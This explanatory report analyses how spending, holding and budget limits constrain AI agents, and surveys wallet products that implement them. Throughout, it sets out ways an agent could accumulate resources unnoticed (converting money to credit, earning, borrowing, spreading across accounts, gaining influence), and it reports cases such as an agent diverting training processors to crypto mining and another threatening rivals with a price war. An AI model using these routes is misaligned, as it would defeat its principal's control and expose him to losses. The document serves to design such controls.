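Agents could also learn the thresholds and stay just below them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose keeping the exact triggers secret and changing them over time, as financial auditors do. That would make evasion harder, but an honest company wouldn't know how much its agents were allowed to hold. The system's operators would also have a lot of power, and the researchers acknowledge that a powerful company, or the agents as a group, might gain control of the system.

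*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes measures but reports no tests of them, and it says many still need development. Identities tied to owners look like the most practical place to start, since without them an operator can't add up one owner's holdings, let alone those of a group. Even then, the operator would see only what agents hold inside the market, so a group could stay under every quota by keeping its money and processors elsewhere.

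## Accumulation that passes under all three limits

A single agent can also build up resources without breaking any of its limits. It can turn money into things the limits don't cover, take in more than it spends, or make commitments that require payment only later.

### Conversion

Suppose the agent in the worked example buys $200 of prepaid cloud credit every day instead of working on its task. Each purchase is within the agent's daily limit, and the midnight top-up replaces the money.

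| Day | Cash after the day's purchase | Credit | Total spent | Cash plus credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 | $200 | $200 | $500 |
| 2 | $300 | $400 | $400 | $700 |
| 5 | $300 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,300 |
| 15 | $300 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,300 |
| 16 | $500 (no purchase) | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,500 |

After 15 days the agent controls $3,000 of credit, although its wallet never held more than $500 and it broke neither spending limit.

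The cumulative budget does cap this accumulation. If the agent receives only top-ups, its purchases have cost at most B and its wallet holds at most K, so cash and purchases together, valued at cost, can't exceed K + B, which is $3,500 here. But each new task brings a new budget. After twelve such tasks, the agent would have $36,000 of credit, provided none of it had expired.

Converting money into credit also gets around the daily limit, because using credit isn't a payment. If a processor costs $2 an hour, $200 rents 100 processors for an hour. With $3,000 of credit, the agent, or a thief who steals its login to the cloud service, can rent 1,500 for an hour.

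Other purchases also outlast the payment. An agent can buy a dataset once and copy it any number of times. It can buy a second-hand graphics processor for $200 every day and own fifteen when the budget runs out. It can also open free accounts. A hundred of them with an online service may add up to useful capacity, and no spending limit applies because the agent hasn't paid anyone.

Stored results, such as software or a trained model, are the hardest to notice. An agent that spends $200 a day on rented processors to train a model for its own purposes leaves the same payment record as one that spends the money on its task.

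### Valuing all assets together

The obvious countermeasure is to apply the holding limit to everything the agent has:

H(t) + Σ pᵢ(t) qᵢ(t) ≤ K

Here qᵢ is the quantity of asset i that the agent holds, and pᵢ is the asset's price per unit. With K at $500, the agent that bought credit on day 1 has $300 in cash and $200 in credit, so it can't receive a top-up that night. If it uses $150 of the credit for its work, it can receive up to $150. The limit lets the agent keep spending while preventing it from building up more than $500 in cash and credit.

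This works well for prepaid credit, which has a balance in dollars, but badly for data. Suppose the agent needs a $400 dataset. Using data doesn't use it up, so if the software counts the dataset at cost, the agent has only $100 of room left for the rest of the task. The principal could write off a thirtieth of the price each day, but after 30 days the software would count the dataset as worthless while the agent still had it. The resale price is no better, because a dataset that nobody else would buy can be very useful to the agent.

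The software also needs a list of what the agent owns. Payments leave a record, but a free account or a copied file may not, and the principal can't value an asset he has never heard of.

He can avoid some of these problems by owning the assets himself. If the cloud account and the equipment are in his name, he can cut off the agent's access to them when the task ends, whatever they are worth. That doesn't help with data the agent has already copied elsewhere.

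He can also restrict what the agent may buy. An agent that may pay for computing only after using it can't stockpile credit, though it may lose the discount for paying in advance. A list of approved sellers may not prevent stockpiling, because a cloud provider may sell both processor-hours and credit, a supermarket sells gift cards as well as food, and a payment record often shows only the seller and the amount. Restricting purchases also can't stop the agent from storing results, since it can use processors rented for its task to do other work.

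### Earning

Spending limits cap S in the accounting identity and leave R alone. An agent can therefore grow richer while spending very little.

*Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the company Andon Labs, gives some idea of how much agents can earn. Each agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It looks for suppliers on the internet, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. If it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row, the test ends early. Otherwise, its score is the money in its bank account at the end of the year.

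Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest score so far, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from mid-November. The table compares this score with figures from Andon Labs' leaderboard, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and, for the oldest model, Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

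| Model | Average balance after one simulated year |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Just under $5,500 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017.59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,181.87 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,514.70 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484.21 |

Gemini 4 Carbon multiplied its money by 33, gaining an average of about $44 a day. The models also cost little to run compared with what they make. Provider fees for a simulated year are $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. If agents could earn like this in real markets, a principal could no longer count on stopping one by ending its top-ups.

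A gross budget would still restrain an agent that runs a shop, because it has to pay for stock. Inc. Russia reports that in a version of the test with several competing agents, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50. At those prices, an agent with a $3,000 budget could buy 2,000 bottles and sell them for $4,300, but then it would have to stop buying. An agent that sells written reports has hardly any costs, so the same budget barely limits its income.

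These scores are evidence of ability, but they are little evidence of what agents would do unasked. The agent is told to maximise its bank balance and that nothing else will count. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* classifies the benchmark as a test of whether agents stay reliable over long tasks. In the competitive version, Claude Opus 5 did go beyond the job, starting a wholesale business and planning to install a second machine although the rules gave it only one. But it was still pursuing the profit it had been told to seek, and the researchers acknowledge that the models knew they were in a simulation.

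That knowledge can also lower a score. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th with $9,628.48. According to 新智元, it recognised the test, remembered the paper about it and suspected that its trading partners were fake, so it placed only small orders and missed the wholesale discount. It also bargained poorly and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks its caution explains only part of the result.

An agent running a real shop has done worse than the agents in the simulation. Andon Labs also owns Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that an agent named Luna manages. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, citing Bloomberg, puts the shop's early losses at about $13,000, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that it was still losing money fast in September. Luna started out on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model than those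 at the top of the leaderboard, and a real shop has to pay rent and wages. Even so, the simulated balances of $16,000 are a poor forecast of what an agent would earn running a real shop.

### Capping or sweeping receipts

If customers pay into the agent's wallet, the holding limit deals with most earnings, because the wallet provider can sweep the excess to the principal. Earnings pass under all three limits when they arrive elsewhere or in another form.

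If a cloud company pays the agent in the worked example $150 of computing credit a day for its reports, the agent has $4,500 of credit after 30 days. Its wallet has neither received nor paid any money, so it has used none of its budget, and the K + B ceiling no longer applies. A customer could also pay one of the agent's bills directly to the supplier. In the vending test, GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. An agent can also earn with its principal's own equipment. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, an agent being trained on Alibaba's cloud, diverted processors meant for its training to mining cryptocurrency without any instruction to do so.

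A principal can cap receipts as well as sweep them. With a cap of $1,000 per task, the agent has to stop selling once customers have paid it $1,000. Sweeping is usually better, since the principal gets the money and the agent can keep working. The agent could also get around a cap by doing $5,000 of work, collecting $1,000 and letting its customers owe it the other $4,000. The software would have to count unpaid invoices as receipts to prevent this.

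Both measures require the principal to control where income can arrive. He can have customers pay him directly and forbid payment in kind, but he depends on the agent or its customers to report any other arrangement.

### Borrowing and commitments

An agent can obtain resources before it pays for them. Suppose the agent in the worked example signs ten one-year server contracts on its first day, each costing $150 a month, with the first payment due after 60 days. It can use the servers immediately and pays nothing during its 30-day task, so it breaks none of the three limits. Yet it has created $18,000 of commitments, six times its budget. When the bills arrive, the wallet can block the payments, but the principal may still owe the money.

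The remedy is to count a commitment when the agent makes it. If C(t) is everything the agent has promised to pay and hasn't yet paid, the cumulative budget becomes

S(t) + C(t) ≤ B

The first server contract raises C to $1,800. The second would raise C to $3,600, so the software refuses that contract. When the agent pays a $150 instalment, S rises by $150 and C falls by $150, so the total stays at $1,800. This is the reservation method for model calls, except that the reservation lasts a year instead of a few seconds.

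Due dates also need to be checked against the daily limit. Two $150 instalments due on the same day can't both go through under a $200 limit, even if the budget covers them.

How much to count depends on the contract:

| Contract signed on day 1 | Paid during the 30-day task | Amount to count on signing |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription at $40 a month, paid in advance and renewed only if the agent confirms | $40 | $40, and another $40 at each renewal |
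| Subscription with a free first month, then $40 a month for a year | $0 | $480 |
| $900 of goods on credit, due in 60 days | $0 | $900 |
| Loan of $1,000, with $1,100 due in a year | $0 | $1,100 |
| Service billed by use, with no maximum | Depends on use | Unknown unless the contract has a cap |

A gross budget counts both the $1,100 loan repayment and whatever the agent spends of the $1,000 it borrowed. This overstates the cost to the principal, but it makes borrowing a poor way to get around the budget.

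Counting fails when nobody can state a maximum, as with services billed by use or contracts with open-ended penalties. It also fails when the payment software has no record of the promise. For example, an agent can agree by email to buy something, and whether the agreement binds the principal depends on the law and on the authority he has given the agent. The safest rule is that only the principal can sign contracts or take on debt, but then the agent has to wait for him and he has to read what he signs.

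Andon Market shows how far a commitment can exceed a spending limit. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna, the AI agent running the shop, was to spend less than $100,000. The shop's lease runs for three years at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), which comes to $270,000. Andon Labs signed the lease itself, but if the rent had to come out of Luna's budget, it would use up $100,000 in just over 13 months.

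Wages are a similar case. Luna interviewed and hired two full-time workers, but Fortune (2026) notes that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. This protects the workers if Luna runs out of money, but a limit on Luna's own payments wouldn't cover the cost that its hiring created for the company. bzh.life reports that Luna also applied for credit. A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from applying, so a principal who wants no debt has to forbid borrowing explicitly.

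### Influence, knowledge and goodwill

All of these countermeasures need something to count. An agent can also gain knowledge, as well as goodwill and influence among the people it deals with, none of which has a natural unit. A principal can count contacts or followers, but one contact who runs a bank may be more useful to the agent than a thousand followers.

The accounting identity doesn't describe knowledge or goodwill. An agent has less money after spending it, but it keeps knowledge after using it, and doing a supplier a favour may make the next favour easier to get. The principal can't transfer knowledge or goodwill into his own account. He can delete the agent's notes, but then the agent works less well, and the supplier still remembers that it paid on time.

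An agent often gains such things in the ordinary course of its work. Andon Labs found that the best models in its vending test got good prices, some by bargaining persistently and others by finding better suppliers. A list of cheap suppliers is worth money to a shopkeeper but doesn't appear in any account balance. Luna assigns tasks to its two employees over a messaging service, and its authority over them doesn't appear there either.

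An agent can gain influence by giving up income instead of making a payment. In the competitive version of the test, Claude Opus 5 offered rivals wholesale discounts on condition that they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. A discount reduces the agent's income without adding to its spending. Likewise, if the agent in the worked example gives a customer a $200 report for free to gain goodwill, it gives up $200 of income, but neither R nor S changes.

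Resource caps do not reliably prevent power-seeking, because money is only one source of an agent's power as Turner and colleagues define it. Two agents with $500 each can differ greatly in power if a dozen companies are willing to lend one of them processors. A strict cap on money may even give an agent more reason to look for substitutes that are not tracked.

The substitutes also have limits. An agent that relies on goodwill still needs somebody to supply the processors to train a large model, and the supplier can count them even if the agent's principal can't. A cap on what an agent can buy also means that it needs other people's consent for anything large, and they can refuse. This supports the narrower claim that caps reduce how much power an agent can buy with its principal's money. To find out whether the agent is gaining power by other means, the principal has to look at its messages,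 its promises and the permissions other people have given it.

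## Setting the three limits together

When money does pass through the agent's wallet, a principal can apply all three limits at once. The principal can then easily calculate the most the agent can spend in any period.

### The joint bound

Take a stretch of length τ that starts at time t. By the accounting identity, the agent's spending in that stretch equals what it held at the start, plus what came in, minus what it holds at the end:

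S(t + τ) − S(t) = H(t) + F − H(t + τ)

F is the sum of the refills and any other receipts during the stretch. The agent holds at most K at the start and, unless it has an overdraft, at least zero at the end, so it can't spend more than K + F. A token bucket allows at most b + rτ, and the budget allows whatever is left of it, B − S(t). If every payment has to satisfy all three limits, the lowest of these figures is the bound:

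spending ≤ min(K + F, b + rτ, B − S(t))

Without top-ups, other income or credit, F is zero and the first term is K. An overdraft of $1,000 would add $1,000 to the first term and leave the other two unchanged.

Which limit sets this bound depends on the length of the stretch. With a wallet topped up to $500 each night, a $200 bucket that gains $200 a day and $3,000 left in the budget, the bound starts at $200, rises by $200 a day and stops rising at $3,000 after 14 days. If nobody refills the wallet, the bound stops rising at $500 after a day and a half.

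The bound holds only if the software makes each payment pass every limit. *AESP* (2026) proposes a payment protocol for agents that does this only within a single policy. The protocol checks the size of the payment, the balance it would leave and the agent's rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals, and rejects a payment that fails any check. But an agent can have several policies, perhaps one for daily operations and one for emergencies, and a payment needs to satisfy only one of them. If a principal put a $200 daily limit in one policy and a $1,000 weekly limit in another, the agent could spend $1,000 in a day.

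### The worked example

The agent in the worked example has a calendar-day limit instead of a token bucket, so its curve rises in steps. A stretch of τ days can overlap at most ⌈τ⌉ + 1 calendar days, where ⌈τ⌉ is τ rounded up to a whole number, and the agent can spend up to $200 in each. The table assumes an unused budget and, in the wallet column, the largest possible refill.

| Stretch of time | Wallet allows | Daily limit allows | Budget allows | Most the agent can spend |
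|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar day | $500 | $200 | $3,000 | $200 |
| Ten minutes across midnight | $1,000 | $400 | $3,000 | $400 |
| Seven calendar days | $3,500 | $1,400 | $3,000 | $1,400 |
| 15 calendar days | $7,500 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 30 calendar days | $15,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

A 168-hour period that doesn't start at midnight touches eight calendar days rather than seven, so the period from noon on one Monday to noon on the next allows $1,600.

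An agent that spends as fast as it can ends each day with $300 in its wallet, and the midnight top-up adds $200. It has spent $2,800 by the end of day 14 and uses up the budget on day 15. That midnight's top-up brings the wallet back to $500, which sits unused until day 30, when the principal should take it back.

That $500 serves no purpose, and a thief who can bypass the payment checks could steal it. The wallet should therefore refill to $500 or the remaining budget, whichever is smaller. After day 14, it would refill only to $200, and after day 15 it would not refill.

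The daily limit is twice the $100 a day that would make the budget last the whole month. This leaves room for busy days, but an agent that uses the full allowance every day is idle for half the month. Without a daily limit, the money can run out much sooner. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, reports that Uber used up its AI budget for the year in the first few months. Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) describes the caps that followed, of $1,500 per employee per month for each AI coding tool. Since each tool has a separate allowance, someone who uses three can spend $4,500 a month. Hale (2026), in *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage*, reports that the Army brought limits back after troops used up their allowances faster than expected.

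### Limits that do no work

A limit has no effect if another one always stops the agent first. On this 30-day task, the daily limit caps total spending at $6,000, so a lifetime budget of $7,000 would change nothing. It would matter only if the principal extended the task past day 35, when the agent could first reach $7,000.

The $500 holding limit never stops a payment in the worked example, because the wallet starts each day with more than the agent may spend. It still prevents the agent from stockpiling cash. If the principal lowered it to $150, the $200 daily limit would never stop a payment, because an agent with no other income could not spend that much in a day.

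Stablecoin Insider, a website about digital dollars, discusses a wallet that holds $500 and has a $50 daily cap. It treats the balance as mere inventory and the cap as the real control. The cap does limit what the agent can spend on any one day, but if nobody refills the wallet, the balance limits total spending to $500, which an agent spending at the cap would use up in ten days.

Some software rejects limits that could never take effect. Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, requires per-transaction, daily, weekly and monthly caps for its agent wallets. According to Stablecoin Insider, none of these caps may be larger than the next, so Circle rejects a $100 per-transaction cap combined with a $50 daily cap. The rule still allows some limits that could never take effect, such as a weekly cap of $1,500 combined with a daily cap of $200, which already limits spending to $1,400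 over seven days.

Two limits together can also keep spending below the maximum that either allows alone. Under sliding windows, a cap of $200 per day allows $1,600 in eight days, and a cap of $1,000 per week allows up to $2,000. An agent subject to both can spend at most $1,200, because eight days consist of one full week, capped at $1,000, and one more day, capped at $200.

A spending-rate limit can also make a warning useless. ATXP's *Per-Task Budgeting for AI Agents* suggests treating an agent as suspicious if it uses 80% of its budget in the first 10% of its expected running time. For the agent in the worked example, that would mean spending $2,400 in three days. The daily limit allows $600, so the warning could never go off.

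An idle limit may still be worth keeping as a backup, but only if a different system enforces it, because a second cap in the same software would fail along with the first. A low wallet balance, for example, backs up the daily limit.

### What the combination stops

The table applies the worked example's limits to the six forms of accumulation during one 30-day task. "Blocked" means the accumulation can't pass a fixed amount, "slowed" means it can continue at a limited speed, and "missed" means the limit doesn't restrain it.

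| Form | Holding limit alone | Spending-rate limit alone | Cumulative budget alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling cash | Blocked above $500, because the provider refuses or sweeps the excess | Missed, because saving isn't spending | Missed, because saving uses no budget | Blocked above $500 |
| Spending in a burst | Blocked above $1,000, one full wallet on each side of midnight | Blocked above $400, one allowance on each side of midnight | Missed, because all $3,000 can go at once | Blocked above $400 |
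| Slow steady spending | Slowed to $500 a day by the top-ups | Slowed to $200 a day | Blocked above $3,000 | Blocked above $3,000 |
| Conversion into uncounted assets | Slowed to $500 a day, because each top-up can buy more | Slowed to $200 a day | Blocked above $3,000 of purchases, but free assets are missed | Blocked above $3,000 of purchases, but free assets are missed |
| Spreading over several agents or accounts | Missed, because each wallet has its own $500 limit | Missed, because each agent has its own $200 a day | Missed, because each agent has its own $3,000 | Missed, unless the agents share one set of limits |
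| Earning or borrowing | Blocked above $500 for cash in the wallet, but missed for credit and payment in kind | Missed, because it covers only payments out | Missed, unless it counts commitments | Blocked above $500 for cash in the wallet, but missed for credit and payment in kind |

The three limits together block only what at least one of them would block alone. Combining them helps because different limits block the cases in different rows. The gaps in the last three rows need the other measures described earlier, such as shared budgets and counting commitments when the agent makes them.

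### Choosing the budget

The budget B should be no larger than the most the principal could tolerate losing, because a thief or a faulty agent may waste all of it. B also has to be large enough to cover the task. ATXP recommends listing the paid calls a task needs, totaling their prices and adding 10–20% for failed calls and retries. A task with an estimated cost of $2,600 would get between $2,860 and $3,120, so a budget of $3,000 is about right.

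If the work costs more than the principal can afford to lose, he should split it into stages and release the money for each stage after checking the previous one. Raising B to fit the estimate would defeat its purpose, which is to limit his losses to what he can afford.

PolicyLayer's *What is a Spending Cap?* recommends observing normal spending and setting more generous caps, at two to three times the expected maximum. Both companies sell spending controls, and neither supports its rule with data. The larger margin makes more sense for a daily limit than for a task budget, because busy and quiet days partly cancel out over a month. Suppose an agent spends $87 on an average day, with a standard deviation of $40, or 46% of the average. If the days are independent, the standard deviation of the 30-day total is $40 × √30, or about $219, which is 8% of the average total.

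### Choosing the rate

The spending rate depends on how long the principal takes to notice trouble and stop it. Call that delay D, measured in days. With a calendar-day limit of P, the most an agent or thief can spend before the principal stops it is

exposure = P × (⌈D⌉ + 1)

or the remaining budget, if that is smaller. A delay of 48 hours might seem to expose two days' allowance, or $400. But trouble that starts at 18:00 on Monday and ends at 18:00 on Wednesday touches three calendar days, so the exposure is $600. A principal can also work backwards. If he can tolerate an unnoticed loss of $600 and needs up to 48 hours to react, he should set the daily limit at $600 / 3 = $200.

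If the limit were $1,400 per calendar week instead, an agent could spend the full amount just before the reset and again just after it, which would raise the 48-hour exposure to $2,800. Redpanda, whose software controls agents' spending on AI models, says in *Set Up Budgets* that the weekly reset happens at 00:00 UTC on Monday. That is Sunday evening in New York, when few people are watching their agents' accounts.

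A weekly cap is more useful if it resets when a person reviews the account. In *Setting Up Rules*, Sapiom, another vendor of spending controls, recommends weekly limits to match budget reviews. If the principal reviews the account every Monday when the cap resets, a problem that starts after one review can't cost more than one week's cap before the next review.

Warnings can shorten the delay, and Redpanda lets customers set a warning threshold below the limit. With a threshold of $150 a day, the principal might catch a runaway agent within an hour if he reads the message, but he would get no warning about a thief who takes $140 a day.

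The delay matters most when nobody can reverse a payment, as on a blockchain. In *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, Algithami (2026) warns that a compromised agent could drain a wallet before a person could intervene.

Spark, a cryptocurrency project whose software moves money between lending services, assumes that an attacker may completely take over the account that orders the transfers. To bound the damage, it combines token buckets that limit how much the account can move, rules about where the money can go, and a second account that can freeze the first in an emergency. The exposure with a token bucket is b + rD, so halving D, the time to freeze the account, reduces the exposure as much as halving r, the refill rate.

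Spark's rules are meant to keep money inside its own system, so the amount moved is not the amount lost. An attacker could still make the account trade back and forth at bad prices. Spark therefore tells whoever sets the limits to take into account repeated losing transactions as well as the risk it will accept at each lending service. If each trade lost 1%, a limit of $1 million a day would allow losses of $10,000 a day.

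### Choosing the holding limit

The wallet should hold enough to cover the most the agent could legitimately spend between top-ups. By this rule, a $200 wallet would be enough in the worked example, instead of the $500 one, because the agent can't spend more than $200 between one midnight and the next.

The extra $300 lets the agent work at full speed for another day and a half if a top-up fails. A principal whose top-ups are reliable could lower K to $200 without interrupting any work, and a thief who got past the payment checks would then find at most $200 in the wallet. If a person sends the top-ups by hand and doesn't work weekends, the wallet may need $600 to last from Friday evening to Monday evening.

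The per-transaction cap can be based on the size of an ordinary payment. For agents that make tiny payments to web services, Fireblocks suggests a cap of one digital dollar or less.

### When results arrive late

An honest agent can stay within all its limits and still spend badly, and it may be days before anyone can tell. *Who Eats The Spending Gap When Agentic Spend Outpaces Proof Of Impact?*, Popov's October 2026 column for the advertising site AdExchanger, describes a hypothetical brand that gives an agent $200,000 for advertisements. The agent starts moving $1,000 an hour into a new mix of streaming-television and retail advertising. The first useful sales figures take 48 hours to arrive, and by then the agent has committed $48,000 to a change that nobody has evaluated.

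Watching the account more closely wouldn't shorten this delay, because the customers haven't bought anything yet. Popov proposes giving each untested change its own "risk budget", such as $12,000, which the agent can't exceed until the results pass a threshold agreed in advance. If the results arrive late, the agent has to pause rather than raise the cap, and it can't reset the count by moving the money to another channel or agent.

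At $1,000 an hour, $12,000 lasts 12 hours, and the agent would then have to wait another 36 for the results. It could instead spend $250 an hour and run the test for the full 48 hours. Either way, it buys a quarter as much advertising, so its estimate of what the change achieved will probably be less precise. The risk budget has to be large enough for that estimate to be useful.

The agent in the worked example could have a similar cap. If it tries a new data supplier and needs 48 hours to judge the quality, its other limits would let it spend $600 with that supplier before it knows whether the data is good. A $300 cap on untested suppliers would halve that amount and leave the rest of its allowance free for ordinary work.

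Popov also points out that a vendor paid a share of the spending earns less every time its agent pauses. That is a good reason for the brand to set the risk budget itself.

### The cost of more limits

Every limit will sometimes stop legitimate work, and adding more limits makes this happen more often. If three limits each interrupt legitimate work on 2% of days, independently of one another, at least one of them will interrupt it on nearly 6% of days.

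Ghosh's simulated trading sessions, described earlier, give a rough idea of how often limits block honest transactions. The guard refused nine for exceeding the session budget and four because of the limit on the loss from a single trade. Together these were about 7% of the honest transactions that would otherwise have gone through. Safety margins can lead to more refusals. In a separate test of 120 honest cases, the guard refused three large trades with losses between 2.2% and 2.6%, although the limit was 3%, because it allowed for the least favourable prices within a margin of error.

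Separate limits can each be looser than a single limit that has to cap both total and short-term losses. Consider a principal who wants to lose no more than $3,000 in 30 days and no more than $600 in any 48 hours. With only a daily limit, he has to set it at $100 to keep the total to $3,000. With only a budget, he has to release it in portions of $600, at least 48 hours apart, and approve four renewals. With only a wallet that is topped up nightly, he can keep no more than $100 in it. With all three limits, he can let the agent spend $200 on a busy day and needn't approve anything until the $3,000 runs out.

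Combining the limits works only if a company also loosens them. A company that already caps its agents at $100 a day and adds a cumulative budget of $2,000 without loosening the cap will just stop more work.

Frequent interruptions also lead people to raise limits out of habit. When an agent reaches its monthly cap at FluxaPay, a payment service, the user can approve the next payment once or raise the limit. Raising it saves trouble next time, but five increases of 20% turn a $200 limit into $498. The company advises customers to start with conservative limits and relax them as they come to trust an agent. An agent's good record is a reason to expect fewer mistakes, but it doesn't make theft less likely, and a higher limit lets a thief spend more.

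Human approval prevents the agent from raising its own limits. *AESP* requires it for any change that gives an agent more freedom, and Circle asks the user to confirm a new policy with a code sent by email. Neither makes the person think about the size of the new limit. Recalculating the exposure before each permanent increase would help. If the reaction time is still 48 hours, raising the daily limit from $200 to $300 increases the possible loss from $600 to $900.

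People also respond to tight budgets by moving work to tools the budgets don't count. IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month*, reporting on research by the firm SemiAnalysis, describes employees who write early drafts with Microsoft 365 Copilot because it doesn't count towards their AI budgets. That may save their employers money, but the budget figures no longer show how much AI the employees use. An agent with access to an uncounted service could move its work there too.

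Having no limits can cost far more than the interruptions that limits cause. Android Authority's *A company spent $500 million in one month* relays an Axios report that a company ran up a bill of about $500 million for Claude after failing to limit its employees' use. The company is unnamed and the report is second-hand, so the figure deserves some caution.

For an unusually large purchase, raising the daily limit temporarily is better than raising it permanently. If the agent needs $450 of computing one afternoon, the principal can raise the limit to $450 until midnight. The $500 wallet can cover the purchase, and the $450 still counts towards the $3,000 budget, so the temporary limit doesn't increase the most he can lose over the task.

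## How payment wallets, computing clusters and cloud services combine the limits

Few products have settings for all three limits a principal might choose, such as $500 in the wallet, $200 a day and $3,000 in total. Payment wallets mostly cap spending per day or per month. Computing clusters can cap both the number of processors in use and the total processor time. Cloud services limit machines and requests more thoroughly than spending.

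### Payment wallets

Circle requires four caps on its agent wallets, so the wallet in the worked example might have caps of $200 per transaction, $200 a day, $1,400 a week and $3,000 a month. Circle lists no cap on lifetime spending or on the wallet's balance. If the monthly cap renews halfway through the 30-day task, the agent can spend $3,000 before the renewal and another $3,000 after it.

If the user sets no caps, Circle applies a default of 100 USDC a month. A user who sets caps for only one blockchain leaves the others at that default. This is safer than having no limit by default, because a wallet the user has forgotten about can lose only a small amount each month.

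Many blockchain payments begin with an approval, which lets another party (the spender) take up to a stated amount from the wallet later. Circle counts the full amount against the agent's spending limit as soon as the agent submits the approval. If an agent with $200 left for the day approves $150 for a currency exchange that needs only $40, it has $50 left. This is strict but correct, because the spender could take the whole $150.

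But an approval can outlast the day it counts towards. Suppose the agent approves $200 for a different spender on each of five days, and none of the spenders takes any money. The five can then take up to $1,000 on the same day. The daily cap won't stop them, because Circle checks only requests that go through its own service. If the wallet holds $500, they can take only that much until the next top-up.

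The caps also count only USDC and EURC, its euro counterpart. An agent that exchanges $200 a day for another token can later send all those tokens at once without using any of its allowance. The user can narrow this gap by listing the contracts (programs on the blockchain) that the agent may call. Circle recommends such a list for every blockchain the agent uses.

Fireblocks' payment software for agents never holds the private key and has no spending limit of its own. Fireblocks signs each payment only after checking it against the customer's rules. These can include a cap per transaction, a cap per hour or day, a list of approved recipients and an amount above which a person must approve the payment. The rules still apply if a thief takes over the agent's computer. Fireblocks recommends requiring two people to approve any change to the rules.

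The rules don't include a lifetime budget, and the balance serves as one only until the next top-up. The balance isn't a true holding limit either, because it stays small only if the customer sends little money. If someone pays the agent $5,000, the balance rises by that amount and stays there until somebody moves the excess out.

Fireblocks suggests a separate account for each agent or for each team's agents. A separate account for each agent stops a thief who controls one agent from taking another's money, while a team's shared account can have one daily cap for all its agents. Fireblocks also advises customers who can't trust the agent's inputs to prefer exact-amount payments to "upto" payments, which You and colleagues found could take more than the buyer had approved.

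### Spending from the principal's account

One of MetaMask's tools lets an agent spend money without having to hold any. The owner of an account signs a permission, which MetaMask calls a delegation, for the agent to spend from that account. Smart contracts check the permission's rules at every payment, so a compromised agent can't skip the check.

MetaMask's *Caveats reference* lists a rule that limits the total amount, alongside periodic and streaming allowances. Any unused part of a periodic allowance lapses. In an example from MetaMask's *Use spending limit scopes*, a streaming allowance starts at 10 USDC and grows by 0.1 USDC a second until it reaches its maximum of 100 USDC after 15 minutes.

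The total amount is a lifetime budget. MetaMask's *Use ERC-20 token permissions* gives the example of a 50 USDC limit that never resets. A user can also attach several rules to one permission, so the agent in the worked example could have both its $200 daily limit and its $3,000 total. The table shows what each setting allows if the account holds enough money and the permission doesn't expire.

| Rule | Most the agent can spend at once after ten idle days | Most it can spend in 30 days | Most it can spend in a year |
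|---|---|---|---|
| Total of $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| $200 a day | $200 | $6,000 | $73,000 |
| Stream from $200, growing by $200 a day to $3,000 | $2,200 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| $200 a day and a total of $3,000 | $200 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The budget is tied to the permission, not the agent. MetaMask's *Allowance exceeded* explains that the smart contracts record spending under an identifier calculated from the permission's contents, so identical permissions share a budget. If the owner changes a value called the salt, the new permission gets a fresh budget.

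This matters when the owner wants to raise the limit. Suppose the agent has spent $2,800 of its $3,000, and he decides the total should be $4,000. If he signs a new permission for $4,000 and leaves the old one in force, the agent can spend $7,000 altogether. He should revoke the old permission and sign a new one for the remaining $1,200.

MetaMask lists no rule that caps a balance. Its balance-change rules require a balance to rise by at least a set amount, or to fall by no more than a set amount. These rules are useful for checking a trade but don't limit holdings. An agent with the combined permission could send $200 a day to a wallet it controls and have $3,000 there after 15 days. The owner can prevent this with a rule that fixes who receives each payment.

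MetaMask also has a server wallet for agents, in which the company's own service checks transactions. MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes a dollar cap on everything that leaves this wallet in any 24 hours. If a transaction would exceed the cap, the service asks the user to approve it on their phone or by email instead of blocking it outright, so the protection depends on how carefully the user reads the requests.

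The service simulates each transaction to estimate its value, and it counts every exchange towards the cap. If an agent changes $100 of USDC into ether and then changes the ether into another digital dollar, it has used $200 of its allowance without paying anybody. But the cap doesn't yet count signatures that authorise someone to take money later, so an agent could sign away more than its daily allowance.

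MetaMask's *Trading modes* describes a cap that applies only in "Guard Mode". "Beast Mode" has no cap and requires approval only when a transaction looks malicious or risky. An agent needs the user's approval to switch to Beast Mode, but switching back takes effect immediately. This is sensible because only the switch to Beast Mode gives the agent more freedom.

### Building the missing limits

None of these wallets has a documented holding limit that blocks incoming money or sweeps out the excess. Blocking it would be difficult because anyone can send tokens to a public blockchain address, as strangers did to Lobstar Wilde's. A provider would instead have to transfer out anything above the limit.

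A principal can build both a holding limit and a lifetime budget from three accounts. The principal puts $500 in the agent's wallet and $2,500 in a funding account, which tops the wallet up to $500 every midnight. Nobody adds money to the funding account, so the agent can't spend more than $3,000 of the principal's money even if the top-up schedule never ends. Anything the agent earns goes to the third account, because the agent could spend it again if it went to the funding account.

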